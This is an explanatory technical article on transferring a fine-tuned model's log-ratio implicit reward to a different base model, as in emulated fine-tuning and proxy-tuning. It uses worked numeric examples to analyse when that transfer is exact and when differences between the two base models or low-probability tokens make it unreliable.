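# Why a log-ratio reward taken from one base model can misbehave on another

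## What is the log-ratio reward, and how is it applied to another base model?

The log-ratio reward measures how fine-tuning changed a language model by comparing the probability the model gives to a piece of text after fine-tuning with the probability it gave before. Researchers use it to transfer the effect of fine-tuning from one model, usually a small one, to another, usually larger, that has not had the same fine-tuning.

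A language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Given a prefix (the prompt and the tokens written so far), the network produces a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. Adding the same number to every logit therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged. To write a response, a program draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the prefix and repeats until it draws the token that marks the end. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

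Developers build these models in stages. The first stage, pretraining, produces a base model by training a network to predict the next token across a vast quantity of text. A base model continues text rather than answering questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave the base version of Llama 3.1 405B the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with scraps of web text about executive orders, online gambling and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a fine-tuned model, gave the name and the dates of the two terms and stopped. The difference comes from fine-tuning, which is further training that may use examples of good answers, human preferences between answers, or rewards that a program can check, such as whether a sum is right.

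### The reward inside a tuned model

A standard way to fine-tune with a reward is to maximise the reward while charging the model for moving away from its base. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from this objective, in which x is a prompt, y a response, r the reward, b the base model and t the model in training:

maximise the average of r(x, y) over responses y drawn from t, minus β × KL(t ‖ b)

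KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it is the average of log t(y | x) − log b(y | x) over responses drawn from t, and it is zero when the two models have the same distribution. The positive number β controls how strongly the model is penalized for departing from the base. Without the penalty, the model could move toward text on which the reward is no longer accurate, or produce only a few high-scoring answers.

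The objective has an exact solution:

t(y | x) = b(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The divisor Z(x) is the sum of b(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. For any candidate model, the objective equals β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of the candidate from the distribution just given. Only the KL term depends on the candidate, and it reaches its minimum of zero when the candidate is that distribution, so that distribution maximizes the objective. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives the same derivation for single tokens and calls the solution an exponential tilt of the base. The reward multiplies the base model's probabilities up or down. If one response earns 0.69β more reward than another, its odds against the other are double what they were under the base model.

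Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two models:

r(x, y) = β × log( t(y | x) / b(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every response to a given prompt. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding such a constant to a reward leaves the optimal model unchanged, so we can drop it. This leaves the log-ratio, log t − log b, which equals the reward divided by β and is called the implicit reward. Direct preference optimization uses this identity to train a model from human preferences without first building a separate reward model. Transfer methods instead use it to compute a reward from two finished models, as Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*. They also point out that nobody can recover β from the two models. The log-ratio therefore shows which responses the training favoured,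 but its scale depends on how that training was set up.

*An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) notes that any fine-tuned model is the solution for some reward, even if its makers never used one. This follows from the identity t = b × (t/b), which holds for any two distributions as long as b gives some probability wherever t does. Every such pair of models therefore has an implicit reward. The identity does not establish whether that reward means anything apart from the base model used to define it, which matters when the reward is applied to a second base model.

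### Moving the reward to another base

Some notation is needed for three models. The source base, b_S, is the model that somebody fine-tuned, and the tuned source model, t_S, is the result; together they are the source pair. The target base, b_T, is the other model. Mitchell and colleagues keep the log-ratio of the source pair as the reward and put the target base in the place of the source base:

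output(y | x) ∝ b_T(y | x) × t_S(y | x) / b_S(y | x)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the right-hand side still needs to be divided by its total. *Portable Reward Tuning* (Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) describes applying the reward to another base as the same maximisation with a new model in the KL penalty. If b_T and b_S are the same model, they cancel and the output is exactly t_S. Otherwise the formula estimates the result of direct tuning, which means fine-tuning the target base itself.

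Emulated fine-tuning, or EFT, is the name Mitchell and colleagues give to sampling from this formula one token at a time. At each prefix, a program runs all three models, multiplies the target's probability for each token v by the source pair's ratio, and divides by the total over the vocabulary:

EFT(v | prefix) = b_T(v | prefix) × [ t_S(v | prefix) / b_S(v | prefix) ] / Z(prefix)

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, arrived at the same operation from work on steering text with several models at once. Their proxy-tuning works on logits, written s:

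proxy-tuned(v | prefix) = softmax[ s_bT(v) + s_tS(v) − s_bS(v) ]

A logit is the logarithm of a probability plus a number that is the same for all tokens at that prefix. The sum in the brackets is therefore log b_T + log t_S − log b_S plus a constant, and softmax removes the constant, which leaves the EFT formula. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the match. They also regroup the sum as s_tS + (s_bT − s_bS), which starts with the small tuned model's logits and adds the difference between the large and small base models' logits. This equivalent form shows that the output depends directly on how the two base models differ.

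Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the intended effect with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small base model spreads its probability over the year of birth and two cities. The small tuned model puts its probability on cities, as the question requires, but not mainly on the right one. The large base model gives more probability to correct facts, including the year, which the question doesn't ask for. The table shows an example with invented numbers, treating each answer as one token.

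| Next token | b_S | t_S | t_S / b_S | b_T | EFT output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Paris (correct) | 0.30 | 0.49 | 1.63 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| Another city | 0.30 | 0.49 | 1.63 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

The ratio cuts the year to a twentieth of its weight and raises both cities by the same factor, so the large model alone determines the choice between the cities. The method is meant to take behaviour from the source pair and knowledge from the target base. It works this well here because fine-tuning changed the probabilities of both cities by the same factor.

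### One total for each token, or one for the whole response

In the original formula, the reward applies to a whole response, and the divisor Z(x) sums a term for every possible response. Computing that sum for the combined model is infeasible. EFT and proxy-tuning instead divide by a total at every token, which Mitchell and colleagues present as an approximation.

Multiplying the EFT token probabilities together gives a fraction for the whole response. The numerator is b_T × t_S / b_S, as intended, because the log-ratio of a response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. The denominator is the product of the totals at each prefix. Two responses to the same prompt pass through different prefixes, so they have different denominators, and their relative weights shift.

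In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) prove that reweighting token by token can differ from reweighting whole sequences when a model's probabilities are raised to a power. This is closely related to the operation here, since raising probabilities to a power also reweights by a reward, in this case a multiple of the model's own log-probability. In their example, the sequences ab, ba and bb have weights 0.40, 0.25 and 0.25, and aa has zero. Squaring each sequence's weight and then adding gives 0.16 for sequences that begin with a and 0.125 for those that begin with b. Adding first and then squaring, as happens when the power is applied to the first letter, gives 0.16 for a and 0.25 for b, so b is now favored. *Power-SMC* (2026) corrects this discrepancy for powers by attaching a weight at each sampling step, but plain EFT has no such correction.

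A result in *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) partly justifies working token by token. The paper shows that if the tuned model is the optimum for its reward, the log-ratio of an unfinished response tracks a forecast of the reward that the finished response will earn. A token's log-ratio then already reflects what is expected to follow it. But the forecast assumes that the small tuned model will write the rest. Under EFT, a different mixture of models writes it, so the forecast may be wrong.

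### Why anyone does this

Mitchell and colleagues wanted, in part, to find out which abilities come from pretraining and which from fine-tuning. Their formula combines the two stages at different model sizes, so they can vary the size used for one stage while keeping the other fixed. Later interest is mostly practical. Reinforcement learning requires the model in training to write many responses at every step, and Feng and colleagues note that each response takes more compute as the model grows. With the log-ratio, a developer can do this training on a small model and reuse what it learned on a larger one.

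Proxy-tuning is also useful for closed models because it needs a model's output probabilities but not its weights, the numbers that fine-tuning changes. Liu and colleagues tried it on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The interface showed only the five most probable tokens at each step, so they used only multiple-choice questions and reweighted the four answer letters.

Chijiwa and colleagues address the problem of base models going out of date. When Llama 3 replaces Llama 2, everyone who tuned Llama 2 for a task has to tune Llama 3 for the same task. Reusing the log-ratio from the old model would spare them that work. This is probably the most attractive use of the log-ratio, and the two base models are likely to have seen different text, since newer knowledge is one reason to switch.

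A simpler plan would be to train the large model to imitate the small tuned one. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy OPD*, explain the trouble with that by splitting the signal which an imitator receives at the start of training:

log t_S − log b_T = (log t_S − log b_S) + (log b_S − log b_T)

The first bracket is what fine-tuning changed. The second is the difference between the two base models, which would pull the target towards the small model's behaviour even if fine-tuning had changed nothing. The log-ratio reward keeps only the first bracket.

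EFT must run three models for every token. Mitchell and colleagues observe that this hardly matters when the target is much larger than the source pair. Several 2026 methods, including those of Feng and colleagues and Fu and colleagues, avoid it by using the log-ratio during training. They adapt on-policy distillation, in which a model trains on its own outputs while another model scores them token by token. The target base generates a response, the source pair's log-ratio scores each token, and a KL penalty keeps the target near its starting point. In the ideal case, the trained target follows the formula above, with an exponent on the ratio to set its strength. After training, the target runs alone.

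All the token-level versions need a shared vocabulary, because the formula combines three numbers for one token, and that token must stand for the same piece of text in all three models. Liu and colleagues stress that the models need not come from the same family (the models that one developer releases under one name), as long as the vocabulary matches. Zhou and colleagues avoid this requirement by scoring longer stretches of text. The large model writes several candidate continuations, a program converts them to ordinary text and then into the small models' tokens, and the search keeps the candidates with the highest log-ratio. Models with identical vocabularies split text into the same tokens, but they can still have been trained on quite different collections of writing.

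Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* that even a log-ratio that captures a real improvement does not help every target. When the base models differ, three faults could be responsible. First, the log-ratio measures change relative to the source base, so it can mix the reward learned in fine-tuning with the small model's prior preferences. Second, where the small models give a token almost no probability, the ratio divides one poorly estimated number by another and may be far too large or too small. Third, the two bases can spread their probability differently over the same possible continuations, so a correction that is the right size for b_S may be too large or too small for b_T.

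## When does a log-ratio from one base model give the right answer on another?

Emulated fine-tuning (EFT) gives the right answer when its output equals t_T, the model that directly tuning the target base with the same data, method and settings would produce. This happens if direct tuning would change the target base by the same factors as fine-tuning changed the source base, so that t_T/b_T equals t_S/b_S for every token, up to one constant factor that renormalising removes.

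The identity behind the log-ratio does not guarantee this agreement, because it holds for every tuned model. Chijiwa and colleagues prove that, for a fixed base, tuned models and rewards correspond one to one if we normalize each reward so that its exponential averages one under the base. Even a model trained to answer every question with "banana" therefore has an implicit reward.

Changing the base in the denominator changes the reward, even if the tuned model stays the same. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) distills a large Qwen3 model into Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. By default, it divides the large model's probabilities by those of the small model's base, assuming no other base is available. When the large model's own version from before reinforcement learning is available, it divides by that version's probabilities instead and calls the change "reward correction".

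### Reweighting and replacement

Fine-tuning can change a base model in two different ways. The first is reweighting, in which tuning multiplies each of the base's probabilities by exp(r/β) and renormalises, where r depends on the text and not on the base. The source base then cancels out of the source pair's log-ratio, leaving r/β minus a constant. Applying this log-ratio to the target base gives b_T × exp(r/β), renormalised, which is exactly what tuning the target directly with the same r and β gives.

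The other way is replacement. Here tuning drives the model toward a fixed distribution p*, such as the distribution of answers in a set of demonstrations, wherever the model started. Both t_S and t_T then equal p*, but the EFT formula gives

EFT output ∝ p* × b_T / b_S

which is wrong by the ratio of the two bases. A vocabulary of three tokens is enough to show both results. The reweighting in the table doubles the weight of token 2 and leaves the others alone, and the replacement has p* = (0.1, 0.8, 0.1).

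| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source base b_S | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Target base b_T | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Reweighting: t_S | 0.462 | 0.462 | 0.077 |
| Reweighting: EFT output | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| Reweighting: direct tuning | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| Replacement: t_S | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Replacement: t_S / b_S | 0.167 | 2.667 | 1.000 |
| Replacement: EFT output | 0.029 | 0.457 | 0.514 |
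| Replacement: direct tuning | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

Under replacement, token 3 gets 51% of the probability instead of 10%. The source base already gave this token 10%, matching the demonstrations, so tuning didn't change its probability and its log-ratio is zero. The target base gives it 60%, and direct tuning would reduce that to 10%. The log-ratio doesn't include this reduction because it measures how far b_S was from the demonstrations. Under replacement, the log-ratio equals log p* − log b_S, so it mixes the reward with the small model's prior, and the second term doesn't depend on what the demonstrations favour.

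*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* describes dividing by b_S as a negation that removes what the two small models agree on. This is accurate under reweighting, because t_S contains b_S as a factor and the division cancels it. Under replacement, tuning has already erased b_S from t_S, so dividing by b_S puts the inverse of the small model's prior into the reward.

In EFT, the factor b_T/b_S can help when the two bases differ mainly in what they know. The three-token example assumes that the small model learned p* perfectly, which a small model often can't do. In the Yo-Yo Ma example of Mitchell and colleagues, the factor supplied the birthplace that the small tuned model didn't know. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and Gong, 2026), a paper on image and video generators, also interprets the formula this way, as the small tuned model multiplied by the "capability gap" between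 the large and small bases. But b_T/b_S also includes every difference in style, formatting and favourite phrases that the two pretraining collections produced, and the formula doesn't separate these from knowledge.

The error also depends on how concentrated the demonstrations are on one token. If p* puts all its probability on one token, EFT does too, and the bases no longer matter. With p* = (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) and the same two bases, token 3 gets about 8% instead of 1%. The error is largest where the demonstrations are split among several acceptable continuations, as in most open-ended writing.

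### Where the usual training methods fall

Supervised fine-tuning on somebody else's answers aims at replacement. Its loss, the average of −log t(y) over the demonstrated answers y, equals the KL divergence of p* from t plus a constant that does not depend on t, so it is lowest at t = p* whatever the base was. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proves that supervised fine-tuning is a special case of learning an implicit reward. It is still replacement rather than reweighting, because in the paper's derivation the base enters the loss only through a term that stays constant as the model changes. That term contributes no gradient, so it cannot hold the model near its starting point. The paper partly makes up for this by lowering the learning rate, which shortens each step away from the base. This improved the models' win rates by up to six percentage points after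 a later round of preference training.

In practice, supervised fine-tuning rarely reaches p*. Developers stop after a few passes through the data, and users send prompts that have no demonstrations. On those prompts, the tuned model's behaviour depends on how the network generalises from its base. So a supervised model probably lies somewhere between reweighting and replacement, and we can't determine where from the loss alone.

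Adding a KL penalty to the supervised loss does not turn it into reweighting either. *PG-SFT* (2026) shows that with a penalty of strength λ on the KL divergence of the base from the tuned model, the training target is a weighted average, with weight λ/(1+λ) on the base and 1/(1+λ) on the demonstrated token. This average adds the demonstrations to the base, but a ratio can transfer only a multiplicative change. With λ = 1 and the numbers in the table, direct tuning gives the target (0.15, 0.50, 0.35), while EFT gives (0.11, 0.34, 0.55). Token 3 is still too probable under EFT, though by less than before.

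Reinforcement learning with the KL penalty from the previous section is reweighting by construction, if training reaches the optimum and both runs use the same reward and β. However, many developers drop the penalty, and *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites several works that report better performance without it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states that the optimum without the penalty puts all the probability on the response with the highest reward, whichever base the training began from. This optimum is a case of replacement in which p* is concentrated on that one response.

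In mathematics or code, though, many answers usually earn the top reward, since every correct solution gets the same score. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove in *RL's Razor* that, with such rewards, policy-gradient training, in which a model learns from its own scored samples, converges to the perfect-scoring model with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. Ideally, this is the base restricted to correct answers and rescaled. The log-ratio of the source pair is then the same for every correct answer, and applying it to the target base restricts that base to correct answers too, so the training amounts to reweighting even without an explicit penalty. The proof assumes a finite set of responses and a convex family of models (one that contains every mixture of its members), and neural networks need not form such a family. It also assumes that training runs to convergence.

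Experiments in the same paper suggest that the choice between supervised and reinforcement learning matters less than where the training text comes from. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to label images of handwritten digits as even or odd, counting any even digit as a correct label for an even image. Supervised training copied one arbitrary distribution over the correct labels, while reinforcement learning could settle on any, and the supervised network forgot more of an earlier task. But when the researchers chose the correct labels closest to the base model's own distribution, the supervised network forgot less than the one trained with reinforcement learning. In a test on science questions, a method equivalent to supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers behaved like reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on a model's own filtered answers therefore belongs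 with reweighting, even though it uses the supervised loss.

Preference optimisation is reweighting if the people comparing the answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds of preferring response A to response B are exp(r(A) − r(B)). Direct preference optimization fits β times the difference between the two responses' log-ratios to the logarithm of those odds. The odds depend only on the people's preferences, so the fitted r is the same for every base. If people prefer A four times out of five, the odds are 4. With β = 0.1, tuning then multiplies the model's odds of producing A rather than B by 4¹⁰, about a million, on both the source and the target.

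This breaks down when the preferences look certain. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) cites an argument by the developers of IPO, a rival method, that direct preference optimization then fits the data at the expense of the KL penalty. If response A wins every comparison with response B, the odds are infinite and the loss keeps falling as B's probability approaches zero, whatever β is. Every preference looks certain in a dataset that records only one comparison per pair. The paper adds that such data usually constrain the ratio between two responses' probabilities but not the probabilities themselves, so the optimum is not unique. Two base models trained on the same comparisons may then end up with different rewards for text that no one compared.

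Most chat models have been through more than one of these stages. If s_S is the source model after supervised fine-tuning and before preference training, then

log t_S − log b_S = (log t_S − log s_S) + (log s_S − log b_S)

where the first bracket is close to reweighting and the second is close to replacement. Mitchell and colleagues used two of the kinds of pair this allows for. Their Vicuna and Falcon chat models came from supervised training on shared conversations, so the second bracket was the whole log-ratio. Llama-2-chat had supervised training followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback. The pairs that Feng and colleagues use come closer to pure reweighting, since the denominator is a model that already had its supervised training and only reinforcement learning separates it from the numerator. Even so, they assume that the tuned model is the optimum of some latent reward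 anchored at its own base; the pair of models cannot confirm it.

### How large the error is

Let D_S = log(t_S/b_S) be the log-ratio of the source pair, and let D_T = log(t_T/b_T) be the log-ratio that direct tuning of the target would produce. By definition, t_T = b_T × exp(D_T). The EFT output is b_T × exp(D_S)/Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to one:

Z = sum of b_T × t_S / b_S = mean of b_T/b_S under t_S

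Dividing t_T by the EFT output cancels b_T. Taking logarithms and averaging over tokens drawn from t_T then gives the error as a KL divergence:

KL(t_T ‖ EFT) = mean of (D_T − D_S) under t_T + log Z

The error is zero only if D_T − D_S is the same for every token that t_T can produce. In the reweighting example, the difference is 0.080 for all three tokens and the logarithm of Z (0.923) is −0.080, so the two cancel. In the replacement example, the differences are 1.10, 0.41 and −1.79, with a mean of 0.255 under p*. The logarithm of Z (1.167) is 0.154, and the two add up to an error of 0.409 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). A token drawn from the directly tuned model is therefore typically about two thirds as probable under EFT as it should be.

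For pure replacement D_T − D_S is log(b_S/b_T), and the error becomes

log of the mean of b_T/b_S − mean of the log of b_T/b_S

with both means taken under p*. This gap measures how unevenly the two bases disagree over the tokens that the demonstrations use. If the target base gives every demonstrated token half the probability that the source base gives it, the gap is zero, since renormalising repairs a uniform factor. In the example the factors run from 1/3 for token 1 to 6 for token 3.

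The formula explains an error, but using it to predict one requires D_T, and getting D_T requires tuning the target base, which EFT is meant to avoid.

### A shared reward is not enough token by token

Reweighting makes the move exact for whole responses, but programs apply the log-ratio one token at a time. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derive what the log-ratio of a single token contains when the tuned model is optimal:

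β × log( t(v | prefix) / b(v | prefix) ) = r(prefix, v) + V(prefix + v) − V(prefix)

Here r is the reward for adding token v, and V is the value of a prefix, a forecast of the reward still to come. V is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(future reward/β) over completions sampled from the base. V(prefix) is the same for every candidate token, so renormalising removes it. V(prefix + v) differs from token to token and depends on the base. Two bases with the same reward can therefore have different log-ratios, because their completions after each token earn different rewards.

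Suppose a model must choose between two methods of solving a problem, and the reward multiplies the weight of every correct answer by 4. Both bases choose method A half the time. The source base succeeds 10% of the time with method A and 40% with method B, while the target base succeeds 90% of the time with A and 50% with B. Direct tuning of the target raises its use of A to 60%. EFT lowers it to 37%, because the log-ratio favours B, the method that worked better for the small source model. The target answers correctly 86% of the time under EFT and 90% under direct tuning, against 70% untuned. EFT therefore improves accuracy even though it shifts the target toward the worse method. The same log-ratio would give the right distribution if it were applied to whole responses.

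The same substitution appears in image generation. Xie and colleagues work with flow models, which turn noise into a picture over many steps. At each step, the model computes a velocity, the direction in which to change the picture. They add the difference between the velocities of a small tuned model and its base to the velocity of a larger model. They prove that this multiplies the larger model's distribution by the small models' ratio exactly at each noise level, provided all three models add noise in the same way during training. They also prove that this ratio equals the small model's value function at that noise level, up to a constant, and they acknowledge that using it in place of the larger model's value function is still an approximation. Their exactness result therefore covers how closely the sampler follows the formula, but leaves open whether the formula matches tuning the larger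 model directly.

Xie and colleagues' results show that the approximation can still be useful. On GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain the right objects in the right places, the transfer raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large from 0.68 to 0.90, while the small tuned model scored 0.93. Their video models depart further from the theory because the developers of the small models limited the tuning by stopping early rather than with a KL penalty, so Xie and colleagues treat that velocity difference as a direction of improvement rather than a calibrated reward. It still raised a 14-billion-parameter model from 0.229 to 0.284 on the preference score used in tuning, slightly above the small tuned model's 0.278. Neither comparison includes a directly tuned large model, so the results show that the transfer helped but not how much of the possible gain it captured.

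### A guarantee for similar bases

A log-ratio should transfer well between two bases that are nearly the same, and Proposition 3.2 of *Portable Reward Tuning* (Chijiwa et al.) makes this precise. The paper's method trains an explicit reward model, but the argument also covers the log-ratio. The proposition makes two assumptions about a single prediction. First, KL(b_S ‖ b_T) is at most some small number ε, which means the target base gives reasonable probability to whatever is likely under the source base. Second, the largest value of exp(r) is at most C times its mean under b_S. For a fixed C, the KL divergence between the source's tuned output and the output on the new base is then O(√ε).

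The second assumption keeps the reward from magnifying small differences between the bases. For a log-ratio, exp(r) is t_S/b_S, and its mean under b_S is 1 because the probabilities of t_S add up to 1. C is therefore the largest factor by which tuning raised any token's probability. It is 1.54 in the reweighting example and 2.67 in the replacement example. But if tuning raises the probability of the opening word of a polite reply from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2, C is 5,000, and a slight difference between the bases' probabilities for that word can have a large effect.

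The proof splits the divergence into two parts:

KL(t_S ‖ EFT) = mean of log(b_S/b_T) under t_S + log Z

Chijiwa and colleagues bound the first part by Cε. For the second, they show that Z is at most 1 plus C times the sum of the absolute differences between the bases' probabilities. Pinsker's inequality limits that sum to √(2ε). The bound on the first part leaves out the tokens for which log(b_S/b_T) is negative, so it can fail. If b_S = (0.5, 0.5), b_T = (0.45, 0.55), and tuning puts all the probability on the first token, the first part is 0.105, while Cε is only 0.010. Including the negative terms adds at most C√(ε/2) to the bound, so the O(√ε) result still holds with a larger constant.

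The guarantee is loose in practice. With C = 2.67 and bases that differ by only 0.01 nats, the repaired bound allows a divergence of 0.54 nats. That is more than the divergence in the replacement example, where the bases differ by 0.60 nats. The bound also covers only one token, and the divergences add up over a response.

A more serious limit is that the proposition bounds the distance from t_S, the output of the small tuned model, while the goal is to match t_T. Under pure replacement, t_S and t_T are the same distribution, so the proposition does bound the error. Under reweighting they differ, and the EFT output should move away from t_S. In the three-token example, the EFT output is 0.476 nats from t_S under reweighting, where the error is zero, and 0.409 nats from t_S under replacement, where the whole distance is error. A smaller distance from t_S therefore doesn't imply a smaller error.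 To draw a conclusion about direct tuning from the proposition, we would also have to assume that tuning similar bases gives similar results. That is plausible for nearly identical bases, but developers adopt a new base largely for the prompts on which it answers differently and better than the old one, and ε is not small on those prompts.

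## What goes wrong where the small models give almost no probability?

The log-ratio is defined for every token at every prefix, because the softmax function never outputs exactly zero and b_S is therefore always positive. A model's effective support is the set of tokens or responses to which it gives enough probability for its estimates to be reliable. Outside the effective support of the source pair, the log-ratio compares two tiny probabilities that training did little to make accurate.

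This can spoil the transfer even when fine-tuning purely reweighted the base model's outputs. The source pair's ratio may be right for every token the small models commonly produce but nearly arbitrary for the rest, and the target base may give those other tokens substantial probability.

### A factor of 100 from almost nothing

Suppose that at some prefix the source base model gives a token a probability of 0.000001 and the tuned source model gives it 0.0001, so the ratio is 100. We can take the ratio to be 1 for every other token, which is nearly exact because so little probability has moved. Users of the small tuned model wouldn't notice the change, since the token would still be drawn only once in ten thousand times at that prefix.

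If the target base gives the same token 1%, the token's weight under EFT is 0.01 × 100 = 1, and all the other tokens together weigh 0.99. The token therefore gets 1/1.99, or about 50%. In the source pair, the change is a KL divergence of about 0.0004 nats, so a KL penalty would hardly discourage it. The EFT output's KL divergence from the target base is 1.6 nats, about 4,500 times as large.

The 50% might be correct. If the fine-tuning reward really favoured that token by a factor of 100, direct tuning would raise it just as much. But a real preference and an accident can give the same log-ratio. *DIAL-OPD* (2026) illustrates this with two pairs of probabilities, (0.08, 0.8) and (0.0001, 0.001), which both give a log-ratio of log 10. The paper compares a teacher model with the student it trains, rather than a tuned model with its base, but the arithmetic is the same. It calls tokens "low-low"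 if both models give them a probability of at most 1%. When the experimenters kept only the 10%, 15% or 20% of tokens with the largest rewards, low-low tokens accounted for a disproportionate share of the reward. They then replaced the low-low tokens with the next-best tokens that were not low-low, using random replacements as a control, and concluded that training on low-low tokens can hinder learning.

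The error can also lower the probability of a correct answer. Suppose the target base has learned a recent fact and gives the right name a probability of 60%. The source base gives that name 0.000002 and the tuned source model gives it 0.00000002, so the ratio is 0.01. Multiplying by this ratio reduces the name's weight to 0.006, against 0.4 for everything else, so its probability drops from 60% to 1.5%. A change this small in the source model's absolute probability can easily be a side effect of training on something unrelated to the name.

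In general, a token with probability q under the target base and a ratio of f ends up with

f × q / (f × q + 1 − q)

if every other token has a ratio of 1. A factor of 100 lifts a token from one in a billion to only one in ten million, which does no harm. A spurious boost therefore matters mainly where the target base already gives the token a real chance and the source base does not. A large disagreement between the bases is what makes the noise dangerous.

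Random errors don't cancel out across tokens either, because EFT exponentiates the log-ratios, so overestimates add more probability than underestimates remove. If the log-ratios of improbable tokens have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 3, a typical ratio is too large or too small by a factor of 20, and the average factor is exp(3²/2), or about 90. If the target base spreads 1% of its probability over many thousands of such tokens, EFT would raise their combined share to nearly half.

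### Why the small numbers are unreliable

Small probabilities take much more data to estimate than large ones. Estimating a probability of 10% to within a tenth of its value by counting what follows a prefix takes about 900 occurrences of that prefix. For a probability of one in a million, the same relative precision takes about 100 million occurrences. Neural networks do better than counting because they also learn from similar prefixes. But their estimate for a rare token depends on how they generalise, with few or no examples to correct it.

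Part of the error comes from the size of the model's hidden state, the list of d numbers from which it computes its logits. Because d is much smaller than the number of tokens in the vocabulary, the model can't set every logit freely, a limit called the softmax bottleneck. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) proves that if a model never underestimates a log-probability by more than δ, it overestimates any probability by at most 1 − exp(−δ). With δ = 0.001, that is about 0.001. An error of this size is trivial for a token at 10%, but a token with a predicted probability of 0.0001 might have a true probability of zero. The log-ratio is a difference of log-probabilities, and a log-probability can be overestimated by any amount. Small models usually have shorter hidden states, so the bottleneck should be tighter in the source pair than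 in the target.

LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) measured such errors directly in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*. Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so they trained a GPT-2-medium model on 1.5 million sentences of web text and treated its output as a language whose probabilities they could compute exactly. They trained new models on a million sentences of this language and tested them on 500,000 others. The new models gave the test sentences too little probability, and the shortfall grew as the sentences got rarer. They also gave too much probability to ill-formed sentences, made with up to 30 random swaps, deletions, insertions and substitutions. Training on 30 million sentences reduced the underestimation but didn't eliminate it, because the improvement levelled off.

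These errors are for whole sentences and for models far smaller than current ones. But the task was easier than learning real language, because most of the learners had the same architecture as the model that defined the language. After about five passes through the training set, GPT-2-medium's error on those sentences fell almost to zero. If a model's probabilities are most accurate on text it has seen, two base models with different pretraining text will be most accurate on different text.

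Some of these errors can cancel in the log-ratio, because the tuned source model starts as a copy of the source base and inherits its mistakes. If both models overestimate a token's probability by a factor of 1,000, the ratio is still right, so the log-ratio can be more accurate than either probability in it. The changes that fine-tuning makes to the probabilities of improbable tokens don't cancel, and much of that change is probably accidental. The fine-tuning data seldom contain those tokens, but their logits still move because they depend on the same weights as the logits of tokens that the data do contain. Finlayson et al. and LeBrun et al. studied single models, so their results don't show how much of the error remains in the ratio between two models.

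### Text that the small models would rarely write

So far, the prefix has been ordinary and only the next token improbable. In prefix-level mismatch, the small models would rarely produce the prefix either. This happens in EFT because the target base helps write the response, and the small models then have to assign probabilities to the tokens that follow. All of those probabilities are extrapolations, including the high ones. A small model may give 90% to a token after a passage quite unlike its training data, so filtering out improbable tokens won't catch the error.

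Differences in pretraining text produce both kinds of mismatch, often in sequence. If an official took office after the source base's training data ends, the official's name is a token-level problem, as in the example above. Once the response contains the name, the sentences after it describe events missing from the small models' training data, so the prefix is mismatched too. A function from a new software library causes the same two problems in code, first when the target names it and then in every line that uses its output. A small model pretrained almost entirely on English may share a vocabulary with a multilingual target, yet most of the right tokens in a Finnish answer would lie outside its effective support. Differences in format are easier to overlook. If the target's pretraining text contained many worked solutions with headings and typeset formulas, the target may open with a heading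 where the source base would begin a sentence, and the small models then score the whole answer in an unfamiliar layout.

A related problem in statistics is density-ratio estimation, which means estimating the ratio between two distributions from samples of each. The usual method trains a classifier to tell the two sets of samples apart and derives the ratio from its output. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann, 2020) reports that this method typically worked when the KL divergence between the distributions was below about 20 nats and was often severely inaccurate above that. When two distributions are far apart, a classifier can separate the samples almost perfectly even if its ratio is badly wrong, so the samples do little to correct it. Rhodes and colleagues showed this with two bell curves, one of width 1 and the other of width one millionth. With 10,000 samples,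 the estimate was still far off even though only one parameter was unknown, and the error fell only linearly as the number of samples grew exponentially. Their solution was to create a chain of intermediate distributions, estimate the ratio between each pair of neighbours and multiply the results.

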